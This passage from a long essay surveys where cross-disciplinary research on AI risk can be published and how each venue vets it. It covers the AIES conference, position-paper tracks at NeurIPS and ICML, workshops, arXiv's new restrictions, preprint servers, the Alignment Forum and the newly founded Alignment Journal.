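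*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) fits the definition of cross-disciplinary work more exactly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. They start from the idea that no contract can specify what to do in every situation. A contract to carry boxes across a room probably won't mention a vase in the way, but a human worker walks around it because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. The objective that designers give an AI system also omits most of what they care about, but the system has no law or custom to draw on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on systems that could fill the gaps as people do. The paper needs both fields, because its proposal depends on the work on contracts, and without the AI problem it would only review old results in economics.

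In 2020 AIES published *The Windfall Clause* by Cullen O'Keefe, later the lead author of the law-following article, and several colleagues. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a significant part of any profits so large that they could earn them only by transforming the economy. The reason for promising early is that the promise costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. Lawyers would want to know whether a company's directors may legally make this promise, and economists would want to know whether it would change what the company does.

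More recent papers are usually closer to systems that already exist. The 2025 program included *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan. In 2026 Chan published a paper with Chris Schmitz and Lewis Hammond about AI agents flooding government services, which AAAI (2026) lists in another volume of the proceedings. The same volume includes a study in which Lily Stelling and colleagues interviewed experts about the promise and limits of governing AI through evaluations, the tests that developers and others run on AI models.

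### Whether AIES still wants catastrophic risk

The list of topics no longer includes the founders' "Human-level AI", but the 2026 list includes "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The organizers describe the list as only illustrative, so a paper on catastrophic risk would not be off-topic. But they devote most of their introduction to power, institutions and who controls AI, and they especially encourage work grounded in real deployments, so a paper about a system that nobody has built yet starts at a disadvantage.

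The Malmö program supports the same conclusion. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists six paper sessions and four discussion sessions. Their themes include discrimination, health care, education and work, and none of the ten titles mentions catastrophe, alignment or the control of advanced AI. The closest is "Trust, dependence, and human oversight". Sandra Wachter's keynote was about threats to human rights protection, and the panel discussed AI governance as geopolitics.

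Session titles are a crude measure, because organizers group hundreds of papers under a few headings. The individual paper titles are more mixed. The 2026 proceedings include *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, which examines how someone might attack the people and procedures that supervise an AI system, and *The Forager's Dilemma*, about whether AI agents can keep one another aligned. However, a paper on "alignment" may have nothing to do with a catastrophe. In the 2025 program, the word covers papers on cultural differences and on who should help decide a model's values.

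AIES still publishes some work that matters for catastrophic risk, but it now focuses mainly on the harm that AI systems do today. The cause of the change is unclear. Reviewers may have become less willing to accept speculative papers, or AI risk researchers may have stopped submitting them, perhaps because interest in their work had grown at machine-learning conferences. AIES submissions also more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2025, so a steady number of AI risk papers would look like a decline because their share would shrink.

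Authors who find AIES unsuitable have some similar alternatives. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also brings together computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars, and it publishes peer-reviewed proceedings. *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (Bozkurt, Sepúlveda Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's contributions to the June meeting in Montréal, including papers on fact-checkers' use of AI, content moderation in different languages and what people want from AI systems. FAccT's reviewers might be very good at judging a liability rule, but most of its papers concern systems already in use. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) aims to cover both safety and ethics. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, so it has had little time to build a reputation.

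### Why publish among machine-learning researchers

The first argument for machine-learning conferences is their audience. Researchers who want developers to test or restrict their systems are much more likely to reach them at NeurIPS than through a law review. Some of the students who attend these conferences will build the next systems, and an author who wants them to work on safety can show them a problem they know how to start on.

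Reviewers who build AI systems can also catch mistakes that referees in an author's own field might miss. For example, a philosopher may find it convenient to assume that a model has one fixed goal, or a lawyer that its developer can look up why it made a decision.

These reviewers certify very different things in different parts of the conference. In the main track, they mostly judge a finished result, such as a theorem, a new method or an experiment. Acceptance means that specialists thought the result was new and sound. It is much weaker evidence that the problem matters outside machine learning or that the authors have drawn the right legal or ethical conclusion from the result.

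*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows both the appeal and the limits of this arrangement. It appeared at ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences, and turned ideas from several moral theories into test questions for language models. Reviewers could see how often each model gave the answer that the authors counted as correct, and other researchers could try to improve on those scores. But the scores can't settle two questions a philosopher would ask, which are whether these were the right theories to test and whether a model that answers well would also act well.

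The main objection to publishing in machine learning is that authors have to turn every question into something they can measure, so questions they can't measure get left out. This is a fair description of the main tracks, although theorists publish there without running experiments. The organizers partly agree. In its call for position papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks for perspectives that "would otherwise not find a place in the NeurIPS proceedings".

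### Position papers

ICML, the third of the big conferences, opened a track in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a view or a course of action. NeurIPS followed in 2025. The NeurIPS track accepts methods from any discipline "without restriction", and its papers go into the same proceedings as the main track's. Authors can state which disciplines they use to help the chairs find reviewers. Seth Lazar, one of the three chairs for 2026, is the philosopher who announced the *Philosophical Studies* collection on normative theory and AI.

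Authors have nine pages, their title must state the position, and they must repeat it in bold in the introduction. In a separate note of up to 250 words, they explain why the paper belongs in this track. The organizers encourage a section on opposing views and warn that the "urgency or importance of one's position does not justify a lack of rigorous argument". AI risk authors in particular should take this warning seriously, since it is tempting to let the size of a possible disaster make up for a weak step in the reasoning.

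The paper must also be relevant to machine learning and "informed by" its science and practice. This excludes even good arguments if they would interest only lawyers. But a position paper can be about what courts or governments should do, as long as the author shows why machine-learning researchers should discuss it.

Unlike acceptance to the main track, acceptance here therefore means that the reviewers found the argument new, rigorous and worth discussing, whether or not they agree with it.

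The track's first year at NeurIPS went badly in some respects. According to a blog post announcing changes to the track (NeurIPS, 2026), around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive. The chairs had to find emergency replacements, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline to submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Authors were also frustrated that there was no discussion with reviewers. For 2026, the chairs planned to add one and to align the timetable with the other tracks. People who fail to review on time may have the reviews of their own papers withheld.

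Some researchers also complained that the track was biased against technical papers. The chairs think this was partly because they had rejected many papers that only promoted the authors' own method, but they accept that the reviewers' expertise may have been skewed. The complaint counts against the simplest version of the objection about measurement, because it shows that some people thought technical work was at a disadvantage in this part of NeurIPS. In response, the chairs decided to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should bring in more technical expertise, but it may also reduce the share of reviewers who know law or philosophy, which could make things harder for cross-disciplinary authors.

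### The papers that looked machine-written

The 2026 track required people to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. But *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) got the highest possible score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text.

Pangram divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of passages flagged. Even in a paper that scores 100%, a person may have written a good part of each passage.

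The chairs saw this problem and ran the program again with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But the program also misses more AI-written text when passages are shorter. Of ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write, only seven still scored 90% or more.

They also tested for false alarms by having an AI model edit a 100-word passage from each of ten papers that FAccT published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Pangram flagged none of the passages that the model had only proofread, polished, translated or reorganized, but it did flag passages that the model had written or substantially rewritten. Ten passages is a small sample, since a program that wrongly flagged one passage in four would still make no mistakes on ten about 6% of the time. The evidence on unedited human writing is stronger. The chairs ran the standard version on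 159 FAccT papers from 2022, and none scored even 50%, which would be unlikely if the true rate of such false alarms were above 2%.

So it is reasonable to conclude that many authors broke the rule, though it is less certain that any particular author did. The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90% in the stricter test. Another 79 scored at least 80% and gave a further reason for suspicion, such as sharing an author with another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it. For 123 more papers, the authors had until mid-June to show, from earlier versions of the text, that the ideas were their own.

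Position papers seem especially vulnerable. In the track for datasets and evaluations, only 2.1% of a sample of 996 submissions from 2026 got the top score in the standard version. Authors in that track need data or an experiment, whereas an AI model can produce a whole policy argument in a minute, and a reviewer needs much longer to find out that it makes no sense. This is bad for honest cross-disciplinary researchers, because the position paper track suits them best, but reviewers there have the most reason to be suspicious of smooth prose. AIES has a similar rule against AI-written text, with an exception for editing and polishing.

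### What a workshop offers

Workshops are less demanding. Most last a day, and their organizers choose a narrow subject and find reviewers. They accept short papers and usually have no archival proceedings. Acceptance is weak certification because it shows only that a few people who know the subject thought the paper worth discussing. arXiv doesn't count workshop review as peer review when deciding whether to take a position paper in computer science.

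A workshop's narrow subject helps work that falls between fields, because the organizers can recruit the people who care about it. The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022 invited papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", meaning the wider setting in which people use AI. Much of this work was ordinary machine learning with a safety purpose, but the organizers also offered awards for papers that analyzed how their results related to existential risk, a discussion that a main-track author might well cut to save space.

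The workshop on technical AI governance at ICML in 2025 was closer to law and policy. Technical AI governance develops technical methods that help people govern AI, such as ways to verify what a company says about its model. This work requires knowing both what a regulator needs to find out and what a test can reveal, and reviewers who know both are easier to find when a workshop brings them together.

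An author can usually publish a fuller version of a workshop paper later, so she can use the comments to fix the argument before submitting it to a conference or journal. AIES, for example, welcomes extended versions of workshop papers, but asks for substantial new content if the original appeared in formal proceedings. At the workshop stage, a small audience of the right people can be more useful than formal recognition.

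### Where the liability paper would go

The invented liability paper would have little chance in a main track. Its model has two identical companies and an equilibrium that a graduate student could derive, so it adds little to game theory. The author could extend the model to many companies that don't know each other's progress, or run simulations, but that work would take up most of the nine pages, and the rule about damages would shrink to a paragraph of motivation.

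As a position paper, the paper would need a title like *Courts Should Charge AI Developers for the Catastrophes Their Accidents Could Have Caused*. It would also need to give machine-learning researchers a reason to discuss it, and the best one is the one-in-a-thousand risk that the model assumes. Reviewers who test AI systems would ask how anyone could measure that risk. Even if safe trials were possible, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a thousand, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe, so the evidence would have to come from smaller failures and an argument about how often the same fault would lead to something worse.

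A workshop on technical AI governance would be a good place to have this discussion first. If participants concluded that no existing test supports such a number, the author could change the rule, for example by charging a fixed multiple of the actual damage.

AIES would suit the finished argument best. Liability falls under its topics on accountability and redress, and the 2025 program had papers on the European Union's withdrawn AI liability directive and on compensation for people harmed when companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The author could satisfy the preference for real deployments by beginning with a past accident, which is where her rule would apply anyway. But the model, the law and the reply about small risks would have to fit in ten pages, and a philosopher on the committee might think half a page was too little for the reply.

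She would also have time to try for a law review. She could submit to AIES in May, choose the one-page abstract and have the reviews by mid-July. She would then have a few weeks to correct the paper before the law reviews' August season, when she could restore everything she had cut for length. If the AIES chairs had matched the paper with suitable reviewers, a game theorist and a philosopher would have read it before the law reviews' student editors had to decide whether to accept it.

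## The case for releasing work on arXiv and online forums

The liability paper could go online this week, without waiting for AIES's May deadline or the law reviews' August season, and readers could decide whether it is any good. Many AI risk researchers post their work online, and some never submit it anywhere else.

The usual reason for posting work on arXiv or a forum is speed. Scientific American reports that authors often wait half a year or more to publish in a traditional journal, whereas a paper typically appears on arXiv within a day. Advice on testing an AI model is of little use once the developer has replaced the model, and a proposal about a bill is of little use after the vote. Posting early also protects an author's claim to an idea, though at the expense of those who wait for peer review. In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), a participant from robotics, where a paper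 can take a year to come out, said that somebody who posts on arXiv can "almost kill your idea" while others wait for review.

Critics can respond just as fast. Another participant in the AIhub discussion recalled that a group at Berkeley had defeated a set of results before the conference where they were to be presented. A journal would have reviewed the rebuttal separately, after the original papers came out.

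Online papers are also free to read, which matters to legislators' staff and to researchers without a university library. A repository has no page limit that forces an author to cut the law or the philosophy, and it doesn't use referees, so nobody has to find one who understands both game theory and accident law. For cross-disciplinary work, these are probably the biggest attractions. But arXiv does reject some papers, and some of its reasons resemble a journal's.

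### How a paper gets onto arXiv

arXiv became an independent nonprofit in July 2026, after 25 years at Cornell University. Someone who wants to post in one of its sections for the first time needs an endorsement, which usually comes from an established author in that section. The endorser must have posted enough papers there between three months and five years earlier. Endorsers don't have to check that the work is correct, but they should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the paper has no connection with current work in it.

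The author then chooses a main heading and can suggest others. The computer science headings include machine learning (cs.LG), game theory (cs.GT) and Computers and Society (cs.CY). Computers and Society is the natural place for research on AI governance, but it also covers many other subjects. In early January 2025 it included a paper on NFTs and intellectual property law that the *American Business Law Journal* had already published, and another on how external factors affect the occurrence of emergencies.

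Next, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the subject looks at the paper and can move it to a different heading or decline it. Moderators don't review the argument or give feedback. They may decline a paper because it lacks originality or significance, because it doesn't fit arXiv's headings, or because arXiv doesn't serve its intended readers. Acceptance by a journal doesn't guarantee that arXiv will take a paper. So arXiv screens papers by discipline, though much less strictly than journals do.

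arXiv moderators' decisions matter because researchers in some fields find new papers mainly through the site. An astronomer who wanted a paper in the astrophysics section complained that arXiv, rather than respected journals, was deciding who belonged to the community. Nautilus' *What Counts as Science* describes similar accusations of censorship from scientists on the academic fringes, but adds that most users were satisfied with the moderators' decisions.

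### What one moderator turned away

Stuart Shieber founded arXiv's first computer science collection, on computation and language, and moderated that subject for decades. In *Moderating principles* (2022), he explains how he decided what to accept and stresses that the rules are his own, not arXiv's.

He accepted three types of paper. The first answered a specific question, for example by proving a theorem or testing a method. It didn't have to be novel, interesting or even correct, since reviewers judge those things. The second was a systematic review of other papers, and the third described a dataset that readers could obtain. He usually declined anything else, including reports that amounted to "I did a thing".

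Some of his refusals are relevant to cross-disciplinary work. He declined excellent papers in formal linguistics because they contained no real computer science. He also declined papers that applied standard language-processing methods to medical records or student essays, because any contribution they made was to health or education. He thought all these papers deserved a repository, but a different one. He admitted that many fields don't have a good one, and suggested Zenodo, which accepts work from every field.

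Shieber also usually declined short research proposals without results, even if a workshop had published them, though he might accept a more developed one. Under its general *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv likewise typically doesn't accept proposals for future research or opinion pieces. Many AI risk papers describe a problem and suggest how someone might work on it, so these rules could exclude much of the field's work if every moderator applied them strictly.

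His last category was "hyper-interdisciplinary" papers, which combine a topic in language processing with something very distant, such as his made-up example of a theory of meaning based on quantum gravity. He typically rejected these because he couldn't tell whether they were scholarship or a crank's work, and he had no time to find out. He accepted that he might be rejecting a real breakthrough, but thought its author could have explained it in terms a computer scientist would understand.

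A paper on liability for AI accidents is very different from one on quantum gravity, and a moderator for Computers and Society would expect to see some law. But Shieber's difficulty is the same one a journal editor has with a paper from three fields, and a moderator has much less time to resolve it. Shieber's advice also matches what Thornley did for decision theorists.

### Position papers need a venue first

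On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. Authors must submit proof of acceptance, and moderators will probably reject papers without it.

According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and generative AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv's volunteers couldn't read them all and still handle ordinary research papers. These complaints are mostly about review articles, but a few months later the NeurIPS chairs found signs of heavy AI use in position papers submitted to the conference, so arXiv had reason to worry about both.

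arXiv denied that this was a change of policy. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2025) quotes its explanation that neither type had ever been on the list of accepted content. Moderators had let some in at their discretion, because the few that arrived were good. Authors therefore lost a favor and not a right, but the effect on somebody with a finished position paper is the same.

Review at a workshop is generally not enough. In a Hacker News discussion started by dw64 (2025), one commenter objected that specialized workshops now often give much better reviews than conferences, because experts in a small area organize them. That may well be true of a workshop on technical AI governance, but a moderator with hundreds of papers to check can't find out which workshops review papers carefully, and can at least verify a conference acceptance quickly.

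Early news reports made the rule sound much broader than it was. 404 Media corrected an article that suggested arXiv no longer accepted any computer science papers still under review. The Decoder reports that regular research papers are unaffected, including those on the social impact of technology, which arXiv's Computers and Society category is meant for.

This exemption protects much of the research on AI risk, but it depends on the type of paper, not the subject, so filing a position paper under cs.CY doesn't make it exempt. Thornley's theorems are clearly research, and so are the interviews about AI evaluations that Stelling and colleagues published at AIES. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the AI race, which urged researchers to describe their work differently, would probably count as a position paper. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on incomplete contracts could count as either,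 since it applies known results from economics and then proposes a direction for research, and a moderator would have to decide, probably in a few minutes.

Authors whose papers need prior acceptance can no longer use arXiv as a substitute for a venue, because they must first get into one, which is what they found difficult. AIES and the position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS peer-review their papers, so acceptance there should satisfy arXiv. Acceptance by a law review might not, because its editors are students.

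### Who bears the cost

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the burden falls on early-career authors and on people who write about governance. There is a good case for this, since a survey or position paper needs no laboratory and little computing power and is one of the few things a student can write alone. Governance researchers usually want to recommend something, so more of their papers will look like position papers. A delay of several months also hurts someone applying for a job more than it hurts a professor.

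However, the old practice wasn't especially fair to newcomers. According to 404 Media, arXiv accepted review articles when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher. AIES reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, so an unknown author with a good argument might do better under the new rule than under a moderator's discretion. The delay is harder to defend, because a bill may pass while someone who wrote a position paper on it waits for a conference's decision.

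Such an author can still post the paper elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their position papers there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Anyone can post a paper on Zenodo and get a DOI, but it won't appear in the daily arXiv announcements that computer scientists read.

### Stricter endorsement and a one-year ban

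Until January 2026, new authors with an email address from a university or research institute could usually post on arXiv without finding an endorser. Since January 21, authors who haven't posted in the same section before have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, and that AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page on *Math Endorsement*, authors may still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

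arXiv's endorsement requirement will hardly affect a team with a computer scientist who already uses arXiv, because that person can submit the paper. A law professor writing alone will find it harder to submit, since her university email address is no longer enough and she may not know anyone who can endorse her. Independent researchers have even fewer contacts. One who disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation reported that arXiv refused to make an exception.

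In May, 404 Media reported the other change, a one-year arXiv ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it. He explained, in a report that techyes reposted, that if authors clearly haven't checked what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will. A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

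The standard of proof is high. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations of papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. This is a much safer test than an AI detector's score, because no honest author leaves such an instruction in a table. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

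arXiv holds each author responsible for everything in a paper, however the text was produced. This gives a team from several fields a particular reason to be careful, because a game theorist who would probably notice an invented theorem might easily miss an invented court case in a co-author's footnote.

### SSRN, SocArXiv and institute reports

Legal scholars and economists usually post drafts on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier. They don't need a computer scientist's endorsement to post there, and arXiv's rule about position papers doesn't apply. But machine-learning researchers rarely look at SSRN, so an author who wants to reach both groups may have to post the paper on arXiv as well.

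In November 2025, SocArXiv, a repository for the social sciences, stopped taking most new papers about AI. For about three months it turned away papers about AI models and "theories about the future of AI", while considering some empirical social science case by case, according to its director's post announcing a new policy (Cohen, 2026). The moderators wanted less work, time to write a policy, and AI authors to find other outlets. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* states that acceptance is not a judgment of a paper's quality, but during those months a careful paper on catastrophic risk could have been refused along with worthless ones, without anyone judging its argument. The new policy relies on moderators' own judgment, and Cohen rejects automated detection, which the NeurIPS chairs chose to use.

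Research institutes can publish reports under their own names, at whatever length the subject needs and at a time when a government is ready to read them. *Racing to the Precipice*, which models an AI race, appeared as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013, about two years before *AI & Society* published it. An institute may ask outside experts to review a report, but it chooses the reviewers and has usually already decided that the project is worth doing, so readers who don't know the institute have little reason to trust the result.

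An author who only wants to start a discussion could also try the online publication described in ACM SIGCAS's *ACM Computers & Society*. Its editors check for relevance and basic suitability, and accept opinion articles, work in progress and poetry. They don't fully peer review submissions, so publication there wouldn't get a position paper onto arXiv.

### The Alignment Forum and attempts to review its posts

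The Alignment Forum is the most specialized of these outlets. Anyone can read it, but only members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where a larger group can comment. Readers vote on posts and comments, and they often raise serious objections the same day. The author can reply and correct the text.

O'Keefe's forum posts show the benefit of posting work there, since readers debated the comparison with human preferences and the law review article later took it up. Forum readers have thought about such questions more than most referees have. But they also tend to share the author's assumptions, such as that AI systems much more capable than humans are likely, and may not think to question them. Votes reflect what these readers find interesting and are a poor substitute for an assessment by someone who knows the law.

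Hertzmann (2023), in *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers*, makes a related complaint about computer science as a whole. Researchers have plenty of opinions about where their field should go, but they exchange them on social media, at dinners and at small invitation-only workshops, so most of the community never hears them. He proposed that the main conferences add a reviewed track for position papers, and ICML opened one the following year.

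In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to bring review to the Alignment Forum. They asked users which posts deserved a proper review, then published their reviews there. They covered Daniel Kokotajlo's post on what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and Abram Demski's research agenda on how AI systems might learn norms. The reviews were public and signed, much as *Publishing Without Journals* proposes. But the reviewers belonged to the same community as the authors, and volunteers get little reward for the days it takes to review a long post properly.

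LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews and vote. The delay of a year or more helps readers see whether an idea turned out to be useful. But the review comes too late for an author who needs to know within weeks whether a step in her argument fails, and a hiring committee is unlikely to know what a high vote means.

arXiv has a more formal version of this exchange. It accepts papers that comment on another paper, along with a reply from the original authors. Further rounds go into new versions of the same two documents, and each critic gets only one comment per paper. A lawyer could use this to challenge one assumption in a technical paper, although it would take much more effort than a comment on a forum.

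### Whether preprints suit ethical arguments

The practice of posting papers before peer review developed in fields where readers can check results themselves. If a preprint claims that a certain prompt makes a model ignore its safety training, anyone with access to the model can try it. Moral and legal arguments are harder to check. To assess a claim that courts can make defendants pay for harm that hasn't happened, a reader has to know the case law, and many readers of a preprint on AI ethics don't.

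Posting work before review carries other risks. Reporters and officials may repeat an unreviewed claim about what AI will do to people, and few of them will notice if the author later withdraws it. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of large language models, argues that scholarship should be slow and has blamed arXiv for spreading junk that looks like real publications. Posting can also undo anonymous review. In a 2021 survey of reviewers at two computer science conferences, more than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. An unknown student at a little-known university may prefer to stay anonymous until the decision.

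People harmed by an AI system often can't pay for journal articles, and they may need the research while the system is still in use. Slow review doesn't guarantee expert review, and Salib and Goldstein had to present a draft to get expert feedback. Preprints in ethics and law therefore seem to work well when the author sends them to suitable readers and badly when she just waits for comments.

### Posting the liability paper

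ArXiv's decision on the invented liability paper might depend on its title. If it were called *Courts Should Charge AI Developers for the Catastrophes Their Accidents Could Have Caused*, it would plainly be a position paper, and a moderator would ask for proof of peer review. As *Damages and Care in a Two-Company AI Race*, it would answer a question with a model and so pass Shieber's test for a research paper, even if the model were wrong. The author could put the model first and present the rule as an implication, but she would still need an endorser if she had never posted in computer science before.

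SSRN would be simpler, and law review editors are used to articles that have already appeared there. She could then post a summary on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong with a link to the full draft. The Alignment Journal requires a preprint, so she could still submit there later.

A forum reader might quickly notice that the rule has the same bankruptcy problem it was supposed to solve. In the example, the charges for smaller accidents have to average $10 billion for a careless winner. If such a company has a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident, the court must charge it $100 billion when one happens. A company worth $20 billion can pay only a fifth of that, so the average falls to $2 billion. That is less than half of the $10 billion prize, so the model predicts that both companies will take no care at all.

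The author could revise the rule to require developers to buy insurance, or limit it to faults that cause frequent small accidents. Either change would affect the legal argument, so it is much better to learn about the problem in April than from an AIES reviewer in July. But nobody on the forum has to check whether a court could impose such a charge, and the people most interested in AI risk may know little about accident law, so she would have to ask some lawyers to read the draft.

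### Work that its authors kept back

Some research never appears in a journal because its authors don't want it to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies AI risk, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that some results could help others build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to explore ideas without having to consider each time whether the results would be safe to publish. Outsiders couldn't check this work, and a new journal wouldn't have changed that.

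Many forum authors never submit to a journal because they already have the readers they want. So the number of papers missing from journals is weak evidence of how journals treat the subject. Suppose a group finishes twenty pieces of work in a year. It keeps eight private, posts nine on a forum and submits three to journals, which accept one. Someone counting journal articles would find one for the twenty pieces of work, although journals rejected only two.

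## The case for a dedicated journal

According to the founders of the Alignment Journal, only the most popular forum posts reliably get in-depth expert review. They want to review less popular work just as closely and publish it formally. The managing editors are Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national information technology laboratory. They announced the journal in 2026, and on April 7 they and their colleagues set out its features and policies in *An Alignment Journal*.

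The editors began by inviting a few authors to submit. They planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but by October 7 there was no sign that they had done so or that a paper had appeared. The case for the journal therefore depends on its plans and on two earlier trials.

### What the founders find wrong with existing venues

The founders see problems with four kinds of venue. They think traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and are often run by people who don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences are faster, but in their view these favor short-term gains in capability over understanding, and the reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops sometimes attract good work, but they filter submissions poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers.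 Preprints and forum posts come out fastest, but universities don't reward experts for commenting on them.

The founders overstate some of their case. *Philosophical Studies* published Thornley's theorems and the *Virginia Law Review* accepted Salib and Goldstein's article, so authors can persuade editors who are new to the subject, at least when they write for the editors' field. The position paper track at NeurIPS accepts methods from any discipline, although the founders say that conferences often don't support research beyond conventional computer science.

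Their claim that alignment has no good home at other conferences is also doubtful. A year earlier, AAAI (2025) had published a 586-page volume of papers from a special track on AI alignment. The conference held an alignment track again in January 2026, and its schedule (AAAI, 2025) includes a session on the "Safety, Oversight, and Governance of Advanced AI Systems". One paper in that session was about designing systems for reporting harm from general-purpose AI. The founders mostly want to publish theory, though, and a track like this could still be a poor place for it. Their evidence, given in the Alignment Journal's first announcement, is that theoretical work is "commonly reported to be under-served" by conferences, which is weaker evidence than a count of good papers that conferences rejected.

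The people who started the Alignment Forum in 2018 considered starting a journal but decided against it. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their explanation that two decades earlier they might have built a journal or a conference, but they expected an online forum to allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The Alignment Journal's founders agree that review on forums is faster but not that it is more comprehensive, because readers choose what to comment on and nobody has to read the rest.

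### Why they didn't start a conference

Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, which is one argument for starting a conference instead. A conference would bring people together, and its deadline would make authors and reviewers work quickly. It could also require authors to review one another's papers.

The founders wanted to publish papers as they were ready, which an annual deadline prevents. They also thought that deadlines make reviewers careless and that they could pay for fast reviews instead. Running an event would have been a lot of extra work, and they could add one later. Most importantly for cross-disciplinary work, they wanted many reviewers from neighboring fields. A conference that requires its authors to review will mostly get reviewers who already work on the subject.

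### Two trials

The founders' colleagues had already tried the conference model with ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematical side of alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organizers then reviewed papers for a volume of proceedings, which they hoped would connect the Alignment Forum with academia. They said that some academics find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers find academics slow, credentialist and unwilling to face the hard problems. They saw a lot of truth in both complaints.

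The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organizers had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers called the delay "silly" and set a target of two months for the next issue. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the papers were good overall.

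The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025, and ILIAD invited researchers whose papers had been provisionally accepted to give featured talks there. For its proceedings, the organizers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They offered another $100 to one reviewer per accepted paper for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract, this came to about $850 a paper.

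The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference, which is a reason to pay for the whole exchange and not just the first report. It's hard to tell how much the promise of payment helped, since the conference deadline could also explain the prompt reports, and there was no unpaid group to compare with. By April 2026 the organizers hadn't paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

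Unlike the proceedings, the Alignment Journal is archival, so authors take a bigger risk by publishing there while it is new. The founders accept that this may put some authors off, but they expect people to respect an archival publication more.

### Who runs the journal and who pays for it

According to the Alignment Journal, its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, by consensus for now. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead each paper's review. The eight include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the AIES paper on incomplete contracts, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. At least six of the eight work in mathematics, statistics, computer science, engineering or neuroscience.

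Seven people advise on strategy but don't normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI. An adviser can also serve as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added more money, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributes in kind. The parent organization is Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship called PIBBSS. The founders expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit later, and they acknowledge that funders will influence how it develops.

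The parent organization's fellows are likely to submit papers, and in April the founders still hadn't settled a conflict-of-interest policy. None of this shows that the editors will favor anyone.

### From submission to publication

An author first posts the paper under her own name on a preprint server such as arXiv, SSRN or PhilPapers. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, which should help people whose position papers arXiv won't take before peer review. An editor then decides whether to desk-reject the paper.

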